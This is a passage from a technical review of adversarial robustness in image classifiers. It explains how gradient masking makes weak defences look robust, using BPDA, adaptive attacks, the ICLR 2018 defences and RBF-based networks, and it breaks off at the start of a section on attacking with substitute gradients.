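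Researchers still rely on these comparisons, but how much they prove depends on the attacks compared. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. It attacks them with PGD and with a method that estimates the gradient from how small random changes to the input affect the output. The second attack was less effective than PGD on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, which the paper concludes was masking its gradients. For most of the other models, the estimate used only 16 random samples on images of 784 pixels, so its weaker results are weak evidence that those models don't mask their gradients.

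*Fluently Lying* (2026) makes a similar argument about an object detector built from spiking units, which send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. Attacks using the detector's own gradients had a strong effect, while adversarial images made on other networks had almost none. Masking usually produces the opposite pattern. But the images may also have failed to transfer because the networks are too different. The paper leaves attacks that query the detector without gradients, and the full AutoAttack ensemble, to future work.

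Networks with well-behaved gradients can also differ in how well they resist attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients changed direction from step to step in similar ways. The networks differed more clearly in how many steps the attack took to change the predicted label.

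### Working around a bad gradient

If one component blocks the gradient, an attacker can still compute the network's output with that component but replace it during backpropagation with a smooth function that gives similar values. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For instance, rounding barely changes a pixel's value, so the attack can treat the rounding function's slope as 1.

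BPDA's gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than an ordinary one. It still has to use the real component when calculating the network's output. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute to calculate both the output and the gradient, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

Against a randomised defence, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Other defences first move each image towards a set of natural-looking ones. Against these, the attacker can search directly among the images that this first stage would leave unchanged, which avoids differentiating through it.

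Other attacks don't need access to the defended network's gradient. The attacker can make adversarial examples on a similar undefended network and test whether they also fool the defended one. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the loss. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so raising and lowering each one separately takes 6,144 runs of the network for a single step of the attack. Practical versions change groups of values together. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that bring the network closer to a mistake, so it doesn't need to estimate the gradient.

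Evaluators should count a network as robust on an image only if every one of these attacks fails on it. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who uses both can succeed on every image. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks in this way. They also call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence.

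### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tried their methods on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose designers claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. They also included a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not proposed as a defence.

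Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the original papers had set. The preprint reported seven of eight because it did not yet include cascade adversarial training.

| Defence | Source of the bad gradients | Test images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | Discontinuity | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
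| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Discontinuity, sometimes with randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Classed as shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
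| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The accuracies are not directly comparable because the datasets and perturbation budgets differ. For example, the 15% for cascade adversarial training is at ε = 0.015, about half the budget used for ordinary adversarial training. The original paper had reported 16%, so its claim was modest but about right.

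Several of the original evaluations had stopped when attacking became difficult. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units, had used an attack with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps and fixing a numerical fault reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031.

The designers of random resizing called an attack over more of the possible random choices "computationally impossible". Accuracy was 32.8% under their strongest attack and zero under Expectation over Transformation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical and claimed 46% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 9% by treating the generative model as if it left the image unchanged.

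Defense-GAN partly resisted attack. It replaces each image with the closest one that its image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. In practice, the search for the closest image is imperfect and disrupted many of these examples, so the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

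Thermometer encoding is the defence closest to the 2014 argument, because its designers intended it to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It did make the network less linear, but without adversarial training the network was not measurably more robust to the new attack than a standard one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had already undergone such tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what had been claimed. One was k-winners-take-all, a discontinuous activation intended to mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random,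 but the results show that surviving its designer's own adaptive attack was not reliable evidence that a defence was robust.

Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some attacks also maximised a loss that could be high even when the label remained correct, so even a perfect search would have missed adversarial examples. The successful attacks used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

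The problem also appears in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences against attacks that reconstruct training data. It argues that researchers changed the gradients these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks.

### Gradients too small to store

Gradients can also fail because computers round very small numbers to zero. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. If the network is very confident, all these weights are tiny.

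The problem depends on the gap between the highest score and the next highest. With two classes and 32-bit floating point, a gap of 18 is enough for the computer to round the probability of the right class to exactly 1. At a gap a little over 100, the probability of the wrong class is too small to store and underflows to zero.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a way to rescale the scores before computing the loss. They divide all scores by the gap Δ and multiply by a factor t. For two classes, the slope of the loss in the original gap then has the size

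(t/Δ) / (1 + eᵗ)

The slope is small when t is very small, because of the numerator, and when t is large, because of the exponential in the denominator. It is greatest at t ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28/Δ. With more classes, the best t depends on all the scores, so the attack recomputes it at every step.

For the steepened classifier in the earlier thought experiment, rescaling raises the slope at a score of 9.2 from about 10⁻³⁹⁸ to 0.03. Rescaling gives the original classifier exactly the same slope, because dividing by the gap cancels the steepening.

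Yu and colleagues compared losses in a 100-step PGD attack. Rescaling lowered measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points on 14 of their 15 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Measured accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12% on the other, the network with oversized scores that Croce and Hein had already exposed. Severe underflow therefore seems rare in this group.

Rounding may not account for all of the smaller improvements, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives each wrong class. Rescaling also doesn't fix every problem with PGD. One CIFAR-10 network had 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled attack but only 39.76% under AutoAttack.

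### A smooth network that misleads attacks

A network can mask gradients without discontinuities, randomness or numerical faults. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small convolutional network in front of an existing image classifier. This front end is a standard denoising network with a skip connection, which carries the image past the intermediate layers and combines it with their output. Skip connections normally help gradients flow.

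They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only the front end on adversarial examples. The training was light, with a learning rate of around one millionth and at most one pass through the data. Afterwards the front end still returned nearly the same image it received. The table gives results for some of the combined networks, with budgets of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, and a vision transformer is a newer kind of image classifier.

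| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

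Without the front end, PGD reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers to 1% or less. The front end made them look highly resistant to PGD but gave them no real resistance. Boytsov and colleagues showed this with BPDA, treating the front end as if it left the image unchanged. The test samples were small (500 images for CIFAR and 200 for ImageNet), but the differences are far too large to be sampling error.

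Two results also suggested that the gradient attacks were missing adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better than the gradient attacks. And when the researchers raised the perturbation budget to ε = 1, the accuracy of networks with front ends still didn't reach zero.

Boytsov and colleagues also checked for numerical problems by recording the gradients during attacks. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient values were below 0.01 in size, as in networks without a front end. The gradients therefore had reasonable sizes, but following them did not lead to adversarial examples. They do not establish why. One plausible explanation is that adversarial training favors front ends that make PGD fail, and that misdirecting PGD takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming robust.

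The complete AutoAttack ensemble would expose most of these networks because it includes Square Attack, but Boytsov and colleagues also found a simple way around this. They trained three such networks and chose one at random each time the attacker requested an output or a gradient. This switching made it hard to determine whether a change made by Square Attack had helped. With ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70% under AutoAttack's method for randomised networks followed by Square Attack, and 3% under BPDA.

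The random choice blocked Square Attack but not the gradient attacks, which the front ends blocked. Three ResNet-18 classifiers without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under ordinary PGD.

Random ensembles looked even more resistant when the classifiers behind the front ends had been adversarially trained with a small budget. One such ensemble of three had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 94.4% on clean images and 90.8% under AutoAttack's randomised method followed by Square Attack. The best AutoAttack result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was then 71.1%. But adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised networks, but a researcher testing one privately could easily have believed the 90.8% figure.

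*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes further cases. Some settings of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, cause masking and inflate measured accuracy. Some defences use diffusion models to clean an image before classifying it. Evaluators had computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning stage of these defences, and later work corrected the calculation. The review found no single test procedure that covers all of deterministic networks, randomised networks, systems that combine several kinds of input, and systems that act as agents.

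## Radial basis function units

The most common radial basis function (RBF) unit is the Gaussian, whose output is

φ(x) = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the unit's stored centre, ‖x − μ‖² is the squared Euclidean distance (the sum of the squared differences over all inputs), and β controls how quickly the response fades. The output is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. An RBF network computes a weighted sum of such units. People can inspect the units' centres and widths, which is why *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses them to make learned representations easier to interpret.

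A linear unit's output changes in proportion to how far the input moves along its weight vector, so an input far from all the training data can produce the largest output. A Gaussian unit's output falls as the input moves away from the unit's centre. If the output is 0.61 at some distance, it is about 2 × 10⁻²² at ten times that distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe this difference as a tradeoff between precision and recall. For a unit that detects 4s, recall is the share of all 4s that it responds to, and precision is the share of its responses that are to 4s. A linear unit has high recall because it responds to everything far enough in one direction, including many strange inputs that aren't 4s. An RBF unit has high precision but misses any 4 that isn't close to its centre.

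A radial basis function unit can miss many images that show the same shape as its centre. Suppose the centre is an image of a vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving the stroke 2 pixels sideways switches 40 pixels off and 40 others on, which gives a squared distance of 80. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.25, the largest perturbation the 2014 attack allowed, gives a squared distance of only 49.

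### The 2014 tests

The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST had no hidden layer, so it computed its answers directly from the pixels. Its average confidence on clean test images was 60.6%. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%.

A softmax classifier could not have had a confidence of 1.2%, because its ten probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 10%. The RBF outputs are separate scores, so all ten can be close to zero at once.

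The researchers also generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network with a softmax output, 59.8% for a plain softmax classifier, and 0% for the RBF network. Normalisation explains some of this gap, since replacing the maxout network's softmax with ten separate sigmoid outputs cut its error rate to 68%. Distance probably explains most of the rest. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel, so a noise image has an average squared distance of at least 784 from any centre.

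An attack can still fool a network that rejects random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but adding one FGSM step to the noise images caused errors again.

The adversarial examples made against the maxout network give better evidence that the RBF network behaved differently from the others. When softmax and maxout both misclassified an example, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and maxout both misclassified one, they did so 54.3% of the time. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would have matched maxout only about 11% of the time, so the RBF network's mistakes still had a lot in common with the maxout network's.

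The RBF network also made fewer mistakes on these images than softmax did. It gave maxout's wrong answer on 16.0% of all the examples that fooled maxout, compared with 54.6% for softmax. Dividing each figure by the corresponding rate of agreement implies that about 29% of the examples fooled the RBF network and about 65% fooled softmax. Direct attacks fooled the RBF network almost twice as often, 55.4% of the time.

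### Why the error rate stayed high

Small changes accumulate in a squared distance too. If an attacker moves every pixel away from the centre by ε, it rises by

2ε‖x − μ‖₁ + nε²

where ‖x − μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between image and centre. For MNIST at ε = 0.25, the second term is 784 × 0.0625 = 49. If the image originally differs from the centre by 0.1 at every pixel, the first term adds another 39.2, and the squared distance rises from 7.8 to 96. (The limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values reduce this somewhat.)

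A large distance from the right centre lowers confidence, but it causes a mistake only if a wrong centre ends up closer. Suppose the centres for two digits differ by 0.4 at 100 pixels and agree at the other 684, and both units have β = 0.1. An image at the first centre gives outputs of 100% for the right digit and 20% for the wrong one. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.25, moving the 100 pixels where the centres differ towards the second centre. The squared distances to the first and second centres become 49 and 45, so the wrong digit has the higher output, at 1.1% against 0.7%.

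This resembles the 2014 result, but the low confidence comes entirely from the 684 pixels that don't help separate the digits. An attacker who doesn't change them gets an output of 80% for the wrong digit and 54% for the right one. FGSM changes every pixel whose gradient isn't exactly zero, so it can produce much less confident mistakes than the budget allows.

Random noise can lower confidence too. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the first term in the formula mostly cancels, but the 49 remains. A threshold strict enough to reject the adversarial images could therefore also reject noisy digits that a person can read easily.

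The example also shows how an RBF network can behave partly like a linear model. When two units have the same β, the one with the nearer centre has the larger output. Comparing the two squared distances cancels the x² terms, which leaves a weighted sum of the pixels and a flat boundary. Units with different widths bend the boundary, so the 2014 network need not have been exactly linear. Still, this partial linearity may help explain why its mistakes often matched those of softmax.

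RBF units are also hard to train in deep networks. The gradient of a Gaussian unit's output is −2β(x − μ)φ(x), which is almost zero when the input is far from the centre. At β‖x − μ‖² = 20, the factor φ(x) is about two billionths, so a badly placed centre hardly moves during training. An attacker who differentiates the output also gets a gradient near zero, but can avoid this by differentiating the distance instead.

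### Bell curves after a weighted sum

Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, tried to make RBFs trainable by applying them to single numbers instead of whole images. They noticed that the feature values inside a standard convolutional network roughly follow a bell curve when the inputs are MNIST digits. Images of pure noise tend to produce values outside the usual range, especially in higher layers. They therefore replaced ReLU with symmetric activation functions, which respond to ordinary values and suppress unusually high or low ones.

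One of these functions is e^(−z²), a Gaussian RBF in one dimension. The other, mReLU, is a triangular version that takes less compute to evaluate. It rises in a straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 0, falls back to 0 at z = 1, and is zero everywhere else. Like ReLU, mReLU is piecewise linear, but its response is local.

Both functions act on a weighted sum z, so the unit responds to every image whose sum falls within a certain range, however far apart those images are. A large enough shift in the sum can still turn the unit off.

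Zhao and Griffin also prove that two layers of these functions can recognise, to any desired precision, whether an image lies within a given distance of a stored example. This requires a first-layer unit for every pixel of every example, or about 47 million for the MNIST training set. They call the design infeasible in practice, and instead insert the new activations after the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and add a one-dimensional RBF layer at the output. They needed batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, to keep the gradients from vanishing.

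They tested these networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In some versions, they added random noise to the training images or taught the network to label noisy copies of the average training image as nonsense. They report that the networks were about as accurate as standard networks on clean images and much more robust to adversarial examples.

The attack took a single step along the sign of the gradient, towards whichever wrong class had the largest gradient. Zhao and Griffin argue that their networks should need larger perturbations because the activations have small slopes at unusual values. But small slopes could also make a one-step attack fail, especially with mReLU, whose slope is zero outside its narrow range. Zhao and Griffin did not try an iterative or adaptive attack.

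### Rejecting images far from every centre

A classifier could use the low confidence of RBF units as a defence by rejecting inputs that are not close to any centre. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, built such a classifier by putting RBF units at the end of a convolutional network. RBF output layers date back to LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, but designers later replaced them with softmax, which was easier to train.

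In the new design, two convolutional layers with ReLU units reduce the image to ten features. The network transforms these features separately for each digit k and measures their distance dₖ from that digit's centre. It chooses the digit with the smallest distance, or rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold T.

To avoid vanishing gradients, Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained the network on the distances themselves. For an image of digit y, the loss is

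d_y + Σ max(0, λ − dⱼ), summed over all wrong digits j

The first term pulls the image towards the correct centre, and the others push it at least λ away from the wrong ones. The most accurate versions measured distance as a sum of absolute differences. With ReLU features, those distances are piecewise-linear functions of the image, so whatever resistance the network had didn't depend on curved units.

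Before rejecting any inputs, the best network trained with this loss classified 99.22% of clean MNIST images correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional layers with a softmax output. The researchers then tightened the threshold until rejections lowered accuracy to 98% or 95%.

They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with FGSM, an iterative sign attack, a one-step gradient attack and L-BFGS, an optimisation method that looks for a small perturbation. They ran every attack with a software library's default settings. For the first three attacks, the table shows the average number of wrong digits, out of nine, that the attacker could make the network output for each image.

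| Network | FGSM | Iterative sign attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax, noise in training | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| RBF, 98% clean accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| RBF, 98%, noise in training | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| RBF, 95%, noise in training | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The RBF network trained without noise did worse than softmax under the iterative attack, although fooling it took larger changes (a root-mean-square change of 0.175 per pixel, against 0.050). The attack also seems weak, because it reached only about one in nine wrong digits on an undefended network. In a separate test, the iterative attack at the 98% setting fooled an RBF network trained with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) on 99% of the images for at least one target.

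L-BFGS often succeeded where the other attacks failed, so the size of its perturbations is more informative than its success rate. In networks trained with noise, L-BFGS changed each pixel by an average of 0.116 for the RBF network at the 98% setting, about one and a half times the 0.075 for softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that some altered images resembled the target digit closely enough to fool people.

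Even L-BFGS probably missed smaller perturbations. The 95% and 98% settings are the same network with different thresholds, so any image that fools the network at the stricter 95% setting also fools it at 98%. For a given image and target, the smallest fooling perturbation therefore can't be larger at 98% than at 95%. Yet the measured average was 0.116 at 98% and 0.108 at 95%. Either the attack didn't find the smallest perturbations, or the averages cover different sets of successful attacks.

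An adaptive attack would reduce a wrong digit's distance until the network accepted the image as that digit. The targeted attacks came close to this, but used only standard tools. The untargeted attacks lowered the right digit's score and often stopped in the rejected region, where Habib Zadeh and colleagues counted them as failures. Attacks based on the score's exponentials could also have lost their gradient, because λ was 550 in most experiments and e^(−550) is about 10⁻²³⁹, far too small for 32-bit arithmetic. An attack based on distances would have avoided this problem.

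Because a network can reject an image instead of classifying it, a low error rate on adversarial examples doesn't mean that it classifies most of them correctly. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested their strictest noise-trained network on the FGSM examples that had fooled the ordinary softmax network. It misclassified only 0.55% of them, but it rejected 58.8%, so it apparently classified only about 41% correctly.

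Rejection is useful if a person or another system can take over. But an attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from working has an easier task, since they only need to push an accepted image past the rejection threshold. Robust accuracy counts a rejection as a failure, so it should be reported alongside the rate of accepted mistakes.

### RBF units beside ordinary features

*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, 2019) added RBF units throughout a convolutional network, without a reject option. After each convolutional layer, a block of Gaussian units measures how far the features at each position in the image are from a set of centres. Training adjusts the centres, the widths and a matrix that makes the distance account for correlations between features. The network passes on both the RBF outputs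 and the original features.

An attacker can still bypass the RBF units through the original features. The design works as a defence only if later layers rely mainly on the RBF outputs, or if training also makes the original features more robust.

The table gives the results for a three-layer network on MNIST. BIM repeats the FGSM step, and MIM adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs.

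| Attack | ε | Steps | Ordinary network | With RBF blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 1 | 9.7% | 85.8% |
| BIM | 0.3 | 5 | 0.7% | 78.9% |
| MIM | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5% | 64.3% |
| SPSA | 0.3 | not given | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 40 | 13.7% | 81.6% |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for several warning signs of obfuscated gradients and concluded that masking didn't explain their results. Some of their figures suggest that it played a part. On the network with RBF blocks, SPSA was more effective than FGSM or BIM at the same ε, even though it had no access to gradients. On the ordinary network, it was much less effective than either. MIM did beat SPSA on the RBF network, so gradients were still useful there, but they seem to have become less reliable.

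The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed size limit, left accuracy at 98.8%. An attack that can make changes of any size should eventually succeed on almost every image, so 50 steps were probably too few. Even the ordinary network kept 18% accuracy under this attack.

The lowest accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 64.3%, under an attack of only ten steps, and longer attacks with restarts might reduce it further. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy at the same ε under a much stronger attack.

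The method also appeared to help with medical images. In classifying chest X-rays as showing disease or not, the modified network's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% under five steps of BIM, while the unmodified network's accuracy fell to zero. The test set had only 200 images, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 53.5%.

The third test was to outline skin lesions, scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one. With the U-Net architecture, ten steps of attack lowered the RBF version's score from 0.778 to 0.762, and 30 steps lowered it further, to 0.725. Images made to attack the ordinary U-Net lowered the RBF version's score to 0.734, a larger drop than ten steps of direct attack caused.

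Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used standard attacks and did not design one around the RBF blocks. A natural choice for such an attack would be a version of BPDA that computes the gradient only through the ordinary features.

### Proofs and kernel machines

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) proves robustness guarantees for a classifier that compares inputs with stored prototypes, and shows that these guarantees extend to shallow RBF classifiers.

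The triangle inequality gives a minimum distance that an image must move before any nearest-centre classifier can change its label. Suppose an image is at distance d₁ from the right centre and d₂ from the nearest wrong one. Moving the image by a Euclidean length r changes each distance by at most r, so the label can't change while r is less than (d₂ − d₁)/2. For distances of 6 and 9, this limit is 1.5. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε moves it by 28ε, so in this example the label can't change if ε is below about 0.054.

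In a deep RBF network, the same argument covers only changes to the features that reach the RBF units. The earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in those features. A guarantee for the whole network would also need a limit on how much those layers can amplify a change.

Kernel machines are another way to use RBFs without a deep network. A Gaussian kernel machine places an RBF unit at every training example and learns how much each unit contributes to each class. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports strong results for some kernel machines. On KMNIST, a set of small images of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy at ε = 40/255 (about 0.157), compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network.

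The Gaussian response can't be the whole explanation, because machines with the same type of kernel but other training losses kept only 12.5% and 16.2%. The logistic version was also less accurate on clean images than almost all the other models. The comparison may be unfair to the adversarially trained network. In similar tests on clothing images, such networks were trained against a budget of only 8/255. If the KMNIST network was too, the test's budget was five times the one used in training.

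All the attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident. SPSA used the same loss, so its weaker results don't rule out vanishing gradients. The paper acknowledges that attacks tuned for neural networks might make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but describes this as unlikely.

Measured robustness was higher for narrower kernels, whose response fades over a shorter distance, and for less smooth kernels. This fits the 2014 prediction that more local units should resist adversarial examples better, but vanishing gradients could produce the same pattern. Earlier studies that the paper reviews disagree about Gaussian kernels. One found that support vector machines using them were not robust, while another found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness improved robustness substantially.

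The advantage was much smaller on photographs. In four of five comparisons between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most 4%. A small convolutional network without adversarial training did better than the kernel machines when the attacker could change each pixel by up to ε.

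## Units that respond to the largest coordinate difference

A Gaussian RBF unit uses squared Euclidean distance, which is a sum over pixels, so small changes to many pixels add up. In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), de Alfaro replaced that sum with a maximum. He describes his report as "essentially a long answer" to the conjectures that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014.

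His RBFI unit has the output

exp(−max_i (u_i(x_i − w_i))²)

where w is the unit's stored centre and u_i ≥ 0 sets its sensitivity to input i. The "I" refers to the infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images by their largest difference in any one pixel. The output is 1 at the centre, and elsewhere it depends only on the input with the largest scaled difference. An input with u_i near zero has almost no effect, so a unit can respond to many images that match on a few important pixels.

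The unit behaves like a logical And because its output is close to 1 only if every important input is close to its stored value. De Alfaro also used units that compute 1 minus this output, and his main network alternates layers of the two kinds.

### Why small changes no longer add up

Suppose an image is exactly at a unit's centre and u_i = 3 for every pixel. Changing one pixel by 0.3 lowers the output from 1 to e^(−0.81), or about 0.44. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 also lowers it to 0.44, whereas the same change would lower the output of an equally sensitive Gaussian unit to e^(−635).

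Raising a low output is harder. If five pixels each differ from the centre by 1, the output is e^(−9), or about 0.0001. Moving four of them closer has no effect, because the fifth still determines the maximum. Moving all five closer by 0.3 raises the output only to 0.012. MNIST suits these units because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so mismatches tend to be large.

To find the unit's largest slope, let d be the largest scaled difference, max_i u_i|x_i − w_i|. The output is e^(−d²), and its slope in d has size 2d·e^(−d²). This is greatest at d = 1/√2, where it equals √(2/e), or about 0.86. An attacker who changes each input by at most ε changes d by at most ε·max u_i, so the output changes by at most

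√(2/e) · max u_i · ε

For a ReLU unit, the corresponding limit is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The unit's largest slope is 78.4 with the weights from the earlier 784-pixel example. De Alfaro capped each u_i at 3, so the largest slope of an RBFI unit is about 2.6. The largest slope of a Gaussian RBF unit with every u_i equal to 3 would be about 72.

The 2018 report prints the RBFI slope as (2/e)·max u_i², which appears to be a misprint. The report's formula for Gaussian units has √(2/e) and no extra square. The report also gives a combined slope bound of 43.72 for a four-layer network, which is close to the 44 implied by a slope of 2.57 per layer, while the printed formula would give about 1,900.

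A bound of 44 guarantees nothing at ε = 0.3, because it allows each output to change by about 13 and outputs range only from 0 to 1. Even if the correct digit's output is 1 and all the others are 0, the bound rules out a change of label only for ε below about 0.011.

The bound is loose because it assumes every unit is at its steepest point. De Alfaro found that such bounds are also poor for comparing different kinds of network. Penalising the bound during training reduced it from about 275,000 to a few hundred for a ReLU network, but FGSM still fooled the network easily.

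### Training with substitute gradients

RBFI networks were harder to train, as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted for less linear networks. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached only 86.35% accuracy on MNIST when trained with ordinary gradients. As with Gaussian RBF units, badly placed centres barely move during training. The maximum also passes a training signal to only one input at a time.

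De Alfaro left the units' outputs unchanged but used different slopes to compute the training signal. Let zᵢ be an input's squared scaled difference, and z the largest of these. The exponential's true slope has size e^(−z), which he replaced with 1/√(1 + z). At z = 9, this raises the slope from 0.0001 to 0.32. He also sent every input a training signal, scaled by e^(zᵢ − z). An input whose zᵢ is 1 below the maximum receives 37% as much signal as the input with the largest zᵢ.

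These substitutes raised accuracy to 96.79%. De Alfaro also tried Gaussian RBF units and was surprised to find them harder to train than RBFI units, even with substitute gradients.

Training with a substitute gradient can end at a point where following the true gradient would still reduce the loss. Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) tested this in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using the same units, which they renamed "max of weighted distance" (MWD) units. Switching to true gradients late in training improved accuracy on the training images, but only slightly on the test images.

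### The 2018 results

De Alfaro trained ReLU, sigmoid and RBFI networks of the same size on ordinary MNIST images. The table shows their accuracy at ε = 0.3. Iterated FGSM takes ten steps of ε/10, and the noise test mixes 70% of the original image with 30% random pixel values.

| Network | No attack | Noise | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 79.36% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% |
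| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 56.57% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 96.23% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% |

The RBFI network's accuracy seems to drop by less than four points under every attack. But the version of PGD used was weak. It left the ReLU network's accuracy at 67.40%, while a single FGSM step with the same perturbation limit reduced it to 1.98%. Since this version of PGD missed most of the ReLU network's adversarial examples, its failure to find many for the RBFI network can't establish that few exist.

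De Alfaro noticed that his PGD attack was less effective than FGSM. The attack followed the gradient itself instead of its sign and used the AdaDelta optimiser to adjust the step size, and he thought it concentrated on the pixels with the largest gradients. He suggested that thousands or millions of random restarts might make it as effective as FGSM. A simpler remedy would have been to step along the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does for this kind of budget.

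FGSM and its iterated version worked on the ReLU network, but they depend on a useful gradient, which RBFI units often lack. Unless there is a tie, each unit in the first layer passes a true gradient to only one pixel. With 512 such units, at least 272 of the 784 pixels have a gradient of zero, and FGSM leaves them unchanged. De Alfaro acknowledged that the gradient near a valid image gives only limited information about where adversarial examples are.

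### Attacking with the training gradient

The substitute gradients that make RBFI networks trainable can also help an attacker. Using them in an attack is a form of BPDA.

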